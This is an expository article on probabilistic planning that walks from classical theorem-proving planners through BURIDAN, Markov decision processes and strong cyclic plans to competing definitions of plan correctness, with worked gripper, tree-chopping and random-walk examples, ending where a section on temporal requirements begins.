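# Probabilistic planning and what it means to prove a probabilistic plan correct

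## From proving that a plan works to proving how likely it is to work

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, works out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. Early work mostly assumed that every action has exactly the effect its description predicts. In probabilistic planning, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the planner has a probability for each. This uncertainty changes what we can prove about a plan.

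The example here is a robot that has to pick up a block. Its gripper may be dry or wet, and a wet gripper slips. A *state* is a description of everything in the world that matters to the problem at one moment. In this example, that is whether the gripper is dry and whether it holds the block, so there are four states. An *action*, such as drying the gripper, takes the world from one state to another. The *goal* is a condition on states, here that the robot holds the block. A *plan* is any prescription for acting, and the simplest kind is a list of actions to carry out in order. A *run* is one sequence of states that carrying out the plan can produce. The *model* is the mathematical description of all this, and it is what a proof is about.

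### A plan read off a proof

In classical planning, each action has one outcome and the planner knows the initial state, so a plan has only one possible run. The plan's correctness can then be stated as an ordinary theorem: the descriptions of the initial state and the actions imply that the goal is true after the agent carries out the plan.

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, went further and got the plan out of the theorem. He wrote actions as functions on states, so that push(object, b, c, s) stands for the state that results from pushing the object from place b to place c in state s. Suppose the object is at b in the initial state s₁, and the axioms cover two pushes, from b to c and from c to d. His program QA3 then receives the conjecture that some state exists in which the object is at d:

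$$\exists s\; \mathrm{AT}(\text{object}, d, s)$$

A robot needs the plan itself, not just a proof that one exists. QA3's proofs were constructive, meaning that the program had to build the state whose existence it was proving, and Green added a term to the conjecture to record whatever the proof substituted for s. When the proof is complete, the term is push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)). Read from the inside out, it gives the plan, which is to push the object to c and then to d. The proof already shows that this plan works, so no separate check is needed.

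Brachman and Levesque (2005) compress the whole scheme into one line in their lecture slides:

$$KB \models \exists s\,(\mathrm{Goal}(s) \wedge \mathrm{Legal}(s))$$

KB, the knowledge base, is the set of axioms about the initial state and the actions. ⊨ means "entails". Legal(s) means that the agent can execute each action at its point in the plan.

The scheme was slow. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, complained that Green's theorem prover mixed two searches, one for a promising sequence of actions and one for a proof that a given state satisfies the goal. They also objected to the number of axioms, because Green's formulation needs one for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of the boxes when the robot moves. This is the *frame problem*. Their planner, STRIPS, gives each action a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and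 assumes that everything else stays the same. Moving the robot from a to b deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". STRIPS uses theorem proving only within a single state description, to check whether a precondition or the goal follows from it.

This reduced the computation needed for planning, but the planner no longer derived each state from the previous one by logical deduction. It therefore needed a separate proof that its changes to the list of facts match what the actions do. Vladimir Lifschitz supplied the theorem in 1987, and *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, restates it in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. The theorem assumes that the initial description is true and that each action's description is sound. A description is sound if, whenever the precondition holds, the agent can carry out the action, the added facts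 are true afterwards, and any fact that was true and is not on the delete list is still true. Induction on the length of the plan then shows that the agent can execute any plan the system accepts and that everything in the computed final description holds at the end. The plan is therefore correct if that description includes the goal.

So even the classical theorem was conditional on the action descriptions. The definitions in the Isabelle version also make explicit the assumption that an action is a partial function from states to states, so applying an action in a given state leads to at most one next state.

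### Where the theorem breaks

Brachman and Levesque's example includes an axiom that the robot holds an object after any pickup. This axiom is false if the gripper sometimes slips. An accurate axiom would be that after a pickup, the robot either holds the object or is in the same state as before. This weaker axiom does not imply that the plan reaches its goal, because it is also true in a world where every pickup fails.

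Green had already run into a mild form of this problem. He considered an automaton that has to get from a to d, where action i leads from a to either b or c, action j leads from b to d, and action k leads from c to d. QA3 can prove that d is reachable, but the answer it extracts is "i then j, or i then k", and the proof doesn't determine which. Green fixed this by adding a test, which gives the plan "do i; if at b, do j, otherwise do k". Both possible runs of this plan end at d, so the plan provably reaches d.

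The repair works because each branch has a sure way to finish. The gripper has none. If a pickup fails, the robot can look, see that it failed and try again, but the second attempt can fail like the first. However many attempts the plan allows, there is a run in which all of them fail, so no plan of bounded length, with tests or without, has a proof that it reaches the goal. (Plans that loop until they succeed are another matter, and the next section takes them up.)

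The problem therefore has no correct plan, but this conclusion is useless because it treats a plan that fails once in a thousand runs the same as one that nearly always fails. An axiom of the form "this or that happens" can't distinguish the two plans because it doesn't include the probability of each outcome.

### BURIDAN and the threshold

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, changed the definition of success instead. Their planner, BURIDAN, looks for a plan that reaches the goal with at least the probability the user specifies.

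A planning problem in their sense has four parts: a probability distribution over initial states, a goal G, a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and a set of available actions. Each action is a list of possible consequences, and each consequence has a trigger (the condition under which it can happen), a probability and a set of changes to the state. The triggers are exclusive and cover every case, and the probabilities under each trigger add up to 1, so exactly one consequence happens each time. Pickup has four. If the gripper is dry, the robot ends up holding the block with probability 0.95 and nothing changes with probability 0.05. If the gripper is wet, both figures are 0.5. A sequence of actions A₁, …, A_N is a *solution* when

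$$P(G \mid \tilde{s}_I, A_1, \ldots, A_N) \ge \tau$$

where s̃_I stands for the uncertain initial state. For a finite list of actions, τ = 1 brings back the classical demand that every possible run reach the goal. With τ = 0 the empty plan will do.

BURIDAN starts from a plan with no actions and alternates between two operations. *Assessment* computes the plan's probability of success and stops the search if that probability reaches the threshold. *Refinement* changes the plan to try to raise the probability, for instance by adding an action that may bring about a condition the plan needs.

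A classical planner needs no separate assessment step because it can check its plan piece by piece. It records which earlier action guarantees each condition and makes sure that no action in between undoes it. Once every condition is guaranteed in this way, the plan is correct. In BURIDAN, several actions can support the same condition. Two unreliable actions may together make it likely enough when neither would alone, or the second may add nothing. Kushmerick and colleagues give the example of a car whose battery may be dead. If the key starts the car whenever the battery has charge, turning it twice is no more likely to work than turning it once. The planner has to examine the whole plan to find out which case applies.

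A plan can now also be accepted with known risks left in it. In a longer version of the example, the robot must also paint the block and keep its gripper clean. Painting has a one in ten chance of dirtying the gripper, even if the robot paints before picking up the block. A planner that accepts only plans certain to succeed would have to remove that risk. BURIDAN leaves it in and finds a plan (paint, dry, pick up) that succeeds with probability 0.831, above the threshold of 0.8.

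### The Markov decision process

BURIDAN's problem is one case of a more general model. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, survey planning under uncertainty and fit most of its varieties, classical planning included, into the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial distribution P⁰ and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Its defining property is

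$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0, a_0) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The equation means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If a gripper wears out with use, the equation doesn't hold for a state that records only wetness and holding. Adding a count of past attempts to the state makes it hold again, but increases the number of states.

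A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for each history the agent may have observed:

$$\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Here 𝓗 is the set of observable histories and 𝓐 is the set of actions. How complicated the rule must be depends on what the agent can see. For a simple goal like holding the block, an agent that sees the whole state can do as well with only the current state and the number of steps so far as it could with the full history. An agent that sees nothing can use only the step number, so its policy is a fixed list of actions, as in BURIDAN's plans.

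Fixing a policy removes the agent's choices and leaves only chance. What remains is a *Markov chain*, a process in which each state has fixed probabilities for its successors. For a policy that looks at the current state, the chain is

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi(s))$$

so the chance of moving from s to s′ is the chance of doing so under the action that the policy picks in s. For a fixed list of actions the only difference is that these probabilities change from step to step, as the list moves on.

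The chain gives every run a probability, and a set R of runs of n steps gets the sum:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(R) = \sum_{(s_0, \ldots, s_n) \in R} P^0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} P_\pi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

We compute the probability of a set of runs R by multiplying the probabilities along each run in R and then adding the products. A plan's *success probability* is the probability of R when R contains exactly the runs that meet the requirement, which for now means the runs that end with the robot holding the block.

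In most work on MDPs, runs instead have rewards and costs, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value. Success probability is a special case of expected value in which each successful run has value 1 and every other run has value 0.

### The gripper, worked through

The gripper starts dry with probability 0.7, and the robot is not holding the block. The user wants a plan that works at least nine times in ten, so τ = 0.9.

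BURIDAN first tries a single pickup. The robot succeeds with a dry gripper with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and with a wet one with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The sum is 0.815, which is too low. The planner therefore looks for a way to make a dry gripper more likely and puts a drying action in front. Drying a wet gripper works with probability 0.8, and drying a dry one changes nothing. The new plan has six runs:

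| Gripper at start | After drying | After pickup | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | holds block | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| dry | dry | empty | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| wet | dry | holds block | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.228 |
| wet | dry | empty | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.012 |
| wet | wet | holds block | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.030 |
| wet | wet | empty | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.030 |

The probabilities of the three successful runs add up to 0.923, and those of the three failures add up to 0.077. The table therefore proves that the plan is a solution, since 0.923 is above the required 0.9.

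It also shows that a dry gripper missing the block accounts for 0.047 of the 0.077 probability of failure. More drying therefore cannot raise the success probability of a plan with one pickup above 0.95, but adding pickups can. Two attempts without any drying succeed with probability 0.92325, slightly better than drying first, and ten attempts fail only about three times in ten thousand. These figures assume that a second pickup does no harm when the robot already holds the block. Kushmerick and colleagues note that their simple gripper does not capture the robot dropping a held block while trying to pick it up. Adding that possibility may well reverse the ranking of the two plans, even though the arithmetic would be correct in either case.

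Repeated pickups also show why the definition uses a threshold instead of asking for the best plan. In this model, each further attempt raises the success probability without bringing it to 1, so there is no best finite plan, but a plan with two actions meets a threshold of 0.9. Boutilier and colleagues mention that when an agent cannot fully observe the state, the plan with the highest probability of success may be infinitely long.

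### What is certain and what is not

The number 0.923 follows from the model by multiplication and addition, so its proof is as certain as any in arithmetic. It is the probability that the robot will hold the block, not a degree of confidence in the proof. A more rigorous proof wouldn't make the robot more likely to hold the block, but a better plan or gripper might.

If a plan with a classical proof fails to reach the goal, at least one assumption was false: the initial description was wrong, an action did something its description excludes, or the agent did not follow the plan. With a probabilistic proof, the robot can dry its gripper, reach for the block and fail to pick it up even if every assumption is true. Three of the six runs in the table end that way, and the success probability in the theorem already accounts for them. A single success doesn't confirm much either, since a plan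 with a success probability of 0.5 would succeed half the time too. Errors in the numbers used in the probabilistic theorem are therefore much harder to detect by watching the robot, so those numbers deserve more suspicion.

### Sound and complete planners

The proof so far covers one plan, but Kushmerick and colleagues also prove two theorems about BURIDAN itself that apply to every plan it produces.

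A planner of this kind is *sound* if it never returns a plan whose success probability is below the threshold τ. BURIDAN's proof of soundness is short, because the planner returns a plan only after assessing its probability as τ or more. BURIDAN may leave the order of some actions open, in which case the assessor computes the probability for every permitted order and reports the lowest, so the guarantee holds for whichever order the planner returns. A lower bound on the probability is enough for soundness, but an estimate that could be too high is not. Kushmerick and colleagues warn that the planner would no longer be sound if it used a simulation method with no guarantee of convergence. Estimates are still tempting because exact assessment can take time exponential in the length of the plan.

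A planner is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists. BURIDAN's completeness theorem covers only *essential* solutions, those that stop being solutions if any action is removed, so the planner need not produce every version of a good plan with unnecessary actions added. The theorem establishes that some sequence of choices leads BURIDAN to each essential solution. A working program has to try the choices systematically so that it does not follow an unproductive line forever. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Least-Commitment Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994), the conference version, states soundness as a conditional claim that *if* the algorithm terminates, the plan is likely enough to succeed.

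BURIDAN may not terminate when there is no solution, since completeness in this sense only requires it to find a plan if one exists. In the gripper example, if the threshold is 1, no finite sequence of dryings and pickups can reach it. Refinement can always add another pickup, but the resulting plan never passes assessment, so BURIDAN runs forever. A user watching it cannot tell this from a search that is about to succeed.

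In 1994 Kushmerick and colleagues did not know whether a cleverer planner could always detect such cases, but in general no planner can. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) deals with a machine that moves between states at random as it reads a word letter by letter, and ends in an accepting state with some probability. The question is whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given cutpoint. If letters are actions, accepting states are goal states and the cutpoint is the threshold, this is the problem of planning without observations, except that the probability must exceed the threshold, whereas BURIDAN also accepts a plan that exactly meets it. No algorithm answers the question correctly for every such machine and always halts, and undecidability results for probabilistic planning rest on this fact. A planner can prove that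 a plan is good enough by finding it and adding up the probabilities of its successful runs, but for agents that act without observing, no general method can always establish that a good enough plan does not exist.

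## Choosing what "correct" means for a plan with chance outcomes

No fixed number of pickups guarantees that the robot will hold the block, but if the robot can see its gripper, it can check after each pickup and try again until it holds the block. If the gripper starts dry with probability 0.7, the probability that the first n pickups all fail is 0.7 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ, which falls towards 0 as n grows. This looping plan therefore succeeds with probability 1, yet there are still runs in which every pickup fails and the robot tries forever. Planning researchers have proposed several definitions of correctness that treat those runs differently, so whether the plan is correct depends on the definition.

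### One successful run

Levesque's *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (1996) defines correctness for plans that are small programs with loops and sensing actions. Such a plan is correct if the robot knows at the outset that the program will lead to a situation where the goal is true. The definition assumes that actions have no chance outcomes.

The usual example comes from a later paper, *Foundations for Generalized Planning in Unbounded Stochastic Domains* (Belle and Levesque, 2016), in which a robot has to chop down a tree of unknown thickness. Each chop removes one unit, and the robot then senses whether the tree is up or down. The plan is to keep chopping until the tree is down. This loop works for every thickness, whereas a fixed list of three chops would leave any tree thicker than three units standing.

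Belle, in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism*, a longer version of that work, writes Levesque's definition as a formula. The axioms that describe the actions and the plan must entail

$$\forall s\,\big(K(s, S_0) \supset \exists s'\,(T^*(q_0, s, q_F, s') \wedge \varphi(s'))\big)$$

K(s, S₀) means that the robot considers s a possible initial situation. T* holds if the plan, started in s, runs from its first step q₀ to its stopping point q_F and leaves the world in s′. The goal is φ. If the robot knows only that the thickness is between 1 and 10, the plan has to stop with the tree down in all ten cases.

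The same plan has to work in every case. Belle repeats an example by Lin and Levesque in which gold lies behind one door and a tiger behind another. Each arrangement has a plan that finds the gold, but an agent that cannot tell the arrangements apart has no single plan that works in both.

For each starting situation, the formula requires only that *some* successful final situation exists. This is enough without chance outcomes, because the plan has only one run from each start. With chance outcomes, a plan can have many runs from the same start, and the formula is true if any of them succeeds. A plan that tries a single pickup would therefore count as correct even if the gripper slipped 999 times in 1,000.

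Belle and Levesque give a worse case. A robot's goal is to see a coin land tails, but if the first flip lands heads, every later flip will too. The plan "flip until tails" meets the definition because it has a successful run, but with a fair coin, the robot will flip forever half the time.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

In 2003 Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues published three definitions that planning researchers still use. The definitions apply to finite models in which the agent sees the whole state and each action has a set of possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. In Belle's restatement, a plan is a table that gives an action for some states, and the agent stops when it reaches a state with no entry.

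- A *weak* plan can, from each initial state, reach a goal state and stop there.
- A *strong cyclic* plan can still reach a stopping state from every state it may get into, and all its stopping states are goal states.
- A *strong* plan never passes through the same state twice, and all its stopping states are goal states.

A single pickup is a weak plan. Repeating the pickup until the robot holds the block is a strong cyclic plan. The gripper problem has no strong plan. Green's plan for his automaton, which includes a test after the first action, is strong because neither of its runs returns to an earlier state.

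A weak plan is good enough if the agent always gets the outcomes it needs, while a strong plan works even if an opponent chooses every outcome. Neither assumption fits a gripper that slips by chance, and strong cyclic plans are meant for cases like this.

### Stopping and succeeding as separate conditions

Cimatti and colleagues' definitions combine two conditions, that the plan stops and that it stops in the right place. Belle and Levesque separate them, because their models may have infinitely many states, where the combinations behave differently. They use five criteria:

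| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ONE | Some run stops in a goal state. |
| PC (partial correctness) | Every run that stops does so in a goal state. |
| TER (termination) | However a run has gone so far, it has some continuation that stops. |
| BND (boundedness) | There is a number of steps that no run exceeds. |
| ACYC (acyclicity) | No run visits the same state twice. |

PC alone is a weak condition because any plan that never stops will meet it. In finite models that the agent fully observes, weak plans are those that meet ONE, strong cyclic plans those that meet PC and TER, and strong plans those that meet PC and ACYC.

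Suppose each chop removes a unit with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. The looping plan for the tree still meets PC, because it stops only when the tree is down. It meets TER, because after any number of failures the next chops may all succeed. It doesn't meet BND, because there is no limit on how many chops may fail.

BND implies TER as long as the plan always gives an action that the agent can carry out, since a run that cannot go on forever must stop. Without chance, TER also implies BND, because there is only one run and its length is the bound. Acyclic runs are bounded in a finite model, where a long enough run must repeat a state, but not necessarily in an infinite one. For example, if the state of a coin-flipping problem includes the number of heads so far, no run returns to an earlier state, but "flip until tails" can go on for any number of flips. Belle and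 Levesque therefore recommend PC with BND to anyone who wants the guarantee of a strong plan in an infinite model.

None of these criteria uses the probabilities, except to distinguish possible outcomes from impossible ones. For models with probabilities, Belle and Levesque add two quantities:

$$\mathrm{LTER} = \sum_{\sigma \text{ stops}} l(\sigma) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LPC} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{LTER}} \sum_{\sigma \text{ stops in a goal state}} l(\sigma)$$

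Here l(σ) is the product of the outcome probabilities along the run σ. LTER is the probability that the plan stops. For a tree one unit thick and the unreliable chop, the runs that stop have probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, so LTER is their sum, 0.9/(1 − 0.1) = 1. LPC is the probability that the plan has reached the goal, given that it has stopped.

### Why a strong cyclic plan succeeds almost surely in a finite model

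A strong cyclic plan is one that can still reach the goal whatever has happened so far. In a finite model, such a plan reaches the goal with probability 1.

Suppose the plan can get into N different states. From each of them there is a path to a goal state where the plan stops, and the shortest such path has fewer than N steps because it never repeats a state. Every outcome on the path has positive probability, so the whole path does too. Let ε be the smallest of these path probabilities. Wherever the plan is now, it will stop at the goal within the next N steps with probability at least ε, so the probability that it is still running after kN steps is at most

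$$(1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

which tends to 0 as k grows. Changing the outcome probabilities changes ε and therefore how fast this bound shrinks, but the limit stays at 0 unless some possible outcome gets probability 0.

The designer of the gripper therefore doesn't need to know that a wet gripper slips half the time. But requiring success with probability 1 doesn't limit how long the robot takes. If a wet gripper slips 999 times in 1,000, the looping plan still succeeds with probability 1, but it needs 1,000 attempts on average when the gripper is wet.

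In *Beyond strong-cyclic*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues prove a more general version in which the outcome probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. The result holds as long as the set of possible outcomes depends only on the current state and action, the probability of each possible outcome never falls below a fixed positive minimum, and the plan uses finite memory.

The fixed minimum matters for equipment that wears out. Aminof and colleagues compare two actions. One reaches the goal with probability 1/3 at every attempt, so an agent that keeps repeating it succeeds almost surely. The other reaches the goal with probability 1/3 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/27 at the third, and so on. An agent that keeps repeating this action has a total success probability of only about 0.44, even though every attempt has some chance of working.

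### Fairness in place of probability

Planners can't appeal to "probability 1" in models without probabilities, so they assume *fairness* instead. In the form Aminof and colleagues use, a run is fair if, whenever the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome of that action in that state also occurs infinitely often.

In a finite model, this assumption serves the same purpose as ε. A run that never stopped would visit some state infinitely often. By fairness, it would also visit the next state on the path to the goal infinitely often, then the one after that, until it reached the goal and stopped, which is a contradiction. Every fair run of a strong cyclic plan therefore succeeds. Aminof and colleagues also show that, under their conditions on the probabilities, the set of fair runs has probability 1, so a designer who accepts such a probabilistic model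 also accepts fairness.

Fairness is plausible if each failure has a fresh cause, such as a slightly different grip, but false if all the failures have the same cause. In Kushmerick and colleagues' example of the car with a possibly dead battery, a model that leaves out the battery would treat starting and not starting as two possible outcomes of turning the key. "Turn the key until the car starts" is then a strong cyclic plan with a valid proof, but if the battery is dead, the car will never start. Adding the battery's charge to the state removes the proof, because the plan can no longer reach its goal from the state with a dead battery. A reviewer of a strong cyclic plan should therefore check, for each loop, whether the action could turn out differently when repeated.

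### The walk that can always still get home

Belle and Levesque make the stronger claim that TER implies LTER = 1 in *discrete* problems, where the outcomes of each action have separate probabilities that sum to 1 (Proposition 20). They do not require the model to be finite, and the claim is false for infinite models. They give no proof, describing the result as easy to show.

A walker starts some number of steps from home. Each step takes the walker one unit closer with probability 1/3 and one unit further away with probability 2/3, and the plan is to keep walking until home. From distance n, the next n steps all lead towards home with probability (1/3)ⁿ. This is positive for every n, so any unfinished run can still stop, and the plan meets TER. It also meets PC.

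Let h be the probability of ever getting home from distance 1. The walker either gets there on the first step or moves to distance 2 and then has to come one unit closer twice. The walk looks the same from every distance, so each of those two returns has probability h:

$$h = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}h^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/2. The correct one is h = 1/2, because the probability of getting home within k steps never exceeds 1/2. This is true for k = 0, where the probability is 0. If it is true for some k, then the probability for k + 1 is at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, so it is true for every k. From distance n, the probability of getting home is (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand from distance 10. The same probabilities apply to a tree that grows back two times out of three when the robot chops it.

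The argument for finite models fails here because the probability of getting home shrinks toward zero with distance, so no positive ε is a lower bound for every distance. The argument still works for infinite models that have such a bound. In the coin problem that counts heads, for example, the next flip lands tails with probability 1/2 in every state, so the plan stops almost surely.

Assuming fairness doesn't help either, because a run that drifts away forever visits each distance only finitely many times, so it satisfies the fairness condition without ever reaching home.

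Belle's longer version, a preprint dated March 2022, repeats the claim on the grounds that TER already covers every run with non-zero probability. This argument leaves out the runs that never end. Each has probability 0, but there are uncountably many, and together they can have probability 1/2. TER concerns only what can still happen after finitely many steps, so it doesn't limit their total probability.

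The longer version also builds on the claim to handle problems with several possible initial states. It weights each state's LTER by the state's probability and concludes that a plan meets TER exactly if the weighted sum is 1. This fails when the walker starts at distance 1 or 2 with equal probability, because the plan meets TER from both distances but the sum is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8. Both papers also state the implication for continuous models, where it fails for a walker whose step lengths follow a bell curve centred on a point further from home.

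Belle and Levesque correctly prove the converse, that LTER = 1 implies TER in discrete problems. Every run so far has positive probability, so if no continuation of it stopped, LTER would be less than 1. The error also doesn't affect the results about weak, strong and strong cyclic plans, which concern finite models. But Belle and Levesque set out to cover unbounded models, where proving that a plan has no dead ends doesn't prove that it will succeed. A sufficient extra condition is that, from every state the plan can reach, it has at least some fixed positive probability of stopping within some fixed number of steps.

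A finite model doesn't always avoid the problem, because the infinity may be in the plan's memory. Aminof and colleagues describe a model with four states and a policy that keeps a counter, lowers it after one random outcome, raises it after the other, and heads for the goal when the counter reaches 0. The counter is a walker's distance from home. Whether this policy succeeds almost surely depends on the exact probability of lowering the counter, which must be at least 1/2. (Their text has this inequality the wrong way round.)

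### Probability 1 in continuous models

If an action's outcomes form a continuous range, as the landing position of a moving robot does, "every run" and "probability 1" can differ in another way, because a single outcome can be possible and still have probability 0. Belle and Levesque give the example of a robot that picks at random from a set of trees, one for each number between 0 and 1. The tree at exactly 0 is steel, and the others are wood. The plan is to pick a tree and chop until it is down. The robot has probability 0 of picking the steel tree, so LTER = 1. But if it does pick that tree, it will chop forever, so the plan doesn't meet TER.

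Discrete models also have exceptional runs, such as the one in which a fair coin lands heads forever. But after any number of heads in that run, the next flip may still land tails. In the steel tree example, the robot has no way to succeed once it has taken a single action. Almost-sure success in a discrete model therefore guarantees that the agent never reaches a position from which it cannot succeed, while in a continuous model it guarantees only that reaching one has probability 0.

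PC has the same gap. Suppose a robot at position 0 makes one move of random length and must end up anywhere except 0. It does so with probability 1, but the model also includes the outcome in which it moves a distance of zero. If a designer requires every run to reach the goal, no plan with this move passes, even though failure has probability zero.

Belle and Levesque combine three grades of stopping with three grades of reaching the goal, and give a problem for each of the nine combinations:

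| | PC | LPC = 1 but not PC | LPC < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BND** | Chop a tree, each chop certain to work | Make one random move; the goal is any position except 0 | Make one random move; the goal is any position above 0.5 |
| **LTER = 1 but not BND** | Flip a coin until tails, then chop | Flip until tails, then move; any position except 0 | Flip until tails, then move; any position above 0.5 |
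| **LTER < 1** | As above, but a first flip of heads means heads forever | As above, but a first flip of heads means heads forever | As above, but a first flip of heads means heads forever |

In the bottom row, no change to the plan can help, because the agent has to flip and may get stuck. Belle considers it unrealistic to remove this problem by excluding runs that repeat a state, and gives the example of a robot on Mars that falls into a ditch and may never get out. Unless some route avoids the ditch, we can give only a probability of success.

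The drifting walker belongs in the bottom left cell too, with LTER = 1/2 from distance 1, although it can never get stuck. A designer therefore can't tell from an LTER below 1 whether to look for a dead end or for a loop that makes too little progress.

### A score of 1 for a plan that stops half the time

The bottom left cell also shows a problem with LPC. With a fair coin, the plan stops only if the first flip lands tails, so LTER = 1/2. Whenever it stops, the tree is down, so LPC = 1. A designer who asks only for a high LPC would accept this plan, or even one that stopped once in a million runs, as long as the tree was down when it stopped. A plan that never stops has no LPC, because the definition would divide by 0.

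The repair is to leave out the division. Treszkai and Belle (2019), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, use the total probability of the runs that stop in a goal state:

$$\mathrm{LGT} = \sum_{\sigma \text{ stops in a goal state}} l(\sigma) = \mathrm{LTER} \times \mathrm{LPC}$$

LGT is the probability that the agent reaches the goal and stops there. It is 1/2 for both the plan with the coin and the walker at distance 1. Treszkai and Belle consider only finite models and plans with finite memory, so their theorems don't apply to the walker, but the definition of LGT still does.

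They let the user set a threshold for LGT alone or for LGT and LTER together. One of their examples requires that more than 80% of runs stop and more than 60% reach the goal. Setting both can make sense because the two ways of failing may not be equally bad. A robot that stops in the wrong place can be given another plan, but one that keeps flipping a coin is useless until someone interrupts it.

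### When the agent is unsure where it starts

Levesque's definition requires success from every initial state that the robot considers possible, however unlikely. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, proposes two weaker versions for a robot that assigns a probability to each initial state. (The same paper goes on to sensors that give false readings, which belong with the later section on hidden states.)

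In Belle's example, the tree is wooden and one unit thick with probability 0.4, wooden and two units thick with probability 0.4, or metal with probability 0.2. Chopping has no effect on a metal tree. The plan is again to chop until the tree is down. This plan is incorrect by Levesque's definition because it can't succeed if the tree is metal.

One of Belle's versions ignores initial states whose probability is at most a threshold κ. With κ = 0.3, it ignores the metal tree, so the plan is correct. The other version adds up the probabilities of the initial states from which the plan can succeed and requires the total to be at least κ. Here the total is 0.8, so the plan is correct for κ = 0.7.

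The version that ignores unlikely states has a serious flaw, because whether a plan counts as correct depends on how finely the model divides up the possibilities. If the robot considers ten thicknesses equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1. With κ = 0.3, the definition ignores all ten, and every plan counts as correct, including one that does nothing. Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem.

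Both versions still have the weakness of ONE, because they count an initial state as a success if even one run from it succeeds. A plan that makes one attempt and gives up gets full credit for that state even if the attempt works one time in a thousand. Kushmerick and colleagues' definition of a solution fixes this by weighting each initial state by the plan's success probability from it. For the looping plan and the three trees, this also gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8, because the plan succeeds on both wooden trees with probability 1.

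### Best-effort policies

If no plan succeeds almost surely and the probabilities are unknown, a designer can't require a strong cyclic plan or compute LGT. For this case, Aminof and colleagues propose a criterion called *best-effort*. They give a policy one of three values after each history: +1 if it will now succeed with probability 1, −1 if it will succeed with probability 0, and 0 otherwise. A policy is best-effort if, after every history it can produce, no other policy that could have produced the same history has a higher value.

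Their example is an agent at a casino whose goal is to win money. Someone offers it a sum that it can use only to place one of two bets. Each bet may win or lose, and the agent knows neither probability. Refusing the money is not best-effort, because the agent then can't win, but accepting it and placing either bet is best-effort. If a chance event puts the agent in a state from which some policy would succeed almost surely, a best-effort policy must also succeed almost surely from that state.

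Aminof and colleagues prove that a best-effort policy always exists, but a policy with the highest possible success probability may not exist, even for a simple goal. In one of their models, the agent may bet once, and its chance of winning is 1/3 if it bets immediately, 2/5 after waiting one step, 3/7 after two, and so on towards 1/2. Every policy that bets at some point does worse than a policy that waits a little longer, and a policy that waits forever never wins.

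If some policy succeeds almost surely, the best-effort policies are exactly those that succeed almost surely. A designer can easily compute a best-effort policy without knowing the probabilities, by giving all possible outcomes of each action equal probability and finding an optimal finite-memory policy for the resulting model. Under the conditions given earlier (a fixed minimum probability, and possible outcomes that depend only on the current state and action), that policy is also best-effort for every other assignment of probabilities.

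A best-effort policy may still be a poor one. In another of their models, one action leads to the goal with probability 7/10 and the other with probability 1/10, and neither can be retried if it fails. Both policies are best-effort because both values lie strictly between 0 and 1. They are equally good under this criterion, so a user who needs a success probability of at least 1/2 cannot use it to choose between them.

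### What speaks for each criterion

Belle doesn't think any one definition of correctness is the right one. The choice depends mostly on what the designer knows about the actions and which failures matter.

A plan that meets PC and BND has a deadline, and its proof does not use probabilities, so errors in the probabilities cannot invalidate the proof. If a practical plan of this kind exists, there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee, but problems like the gripper have no such plan.

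Strong cyclic plans are most suitable when the model is finite and the designer trusts the list of possible outcomes more than their probabilities. This is common, since it is easier to find out that a gripper can slip than how often it does. However, these plans don't guarantee reaching the goal by a deadline, and the proof assumes that repeated attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

ONE is useful mainly for identifying dead ends, which are states from which no plan meets it. Other plans should avoid these states. LPC is the probability that a robot reached the goal, given that it has stopped, so it can help someone who sees that the robot has stopped but can't see whether it reached the goal. Neither should be the only criterion for accepting a plan.

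Best-effort policies suit an agent that has to act before anyone has estimated the probabilities. Once there are reasonable estimates, a threshold on LGT is more informative. It applies to finite and infinite models, with or without dead ends, but it depends on every number in the model. If the gripper's true chance of slipping is double the estimate but still below 1, a strong cyclic plan still succeeds almost surely, while a plan that only just met a threshold of 0.9 probably now falls below it.

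## Writing the requirement: goals, things to avoid, costs and repeated use

A threshold on the probability of reaching the goal leaves out much of what a user may want. The robot may have to finish by a deadline, stay out of a dangerous area on the way, keep within a budget, or do the same job every day for a year. To prove anything about this, we first have to write it as a condition ψ that each run either meets or doesn't. The requirement then has the form

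$$P_{\ge p}[\,\psi\,]$$

which means that the runs that meet ψ have a total probability of at least p.

### Eventually, always and until

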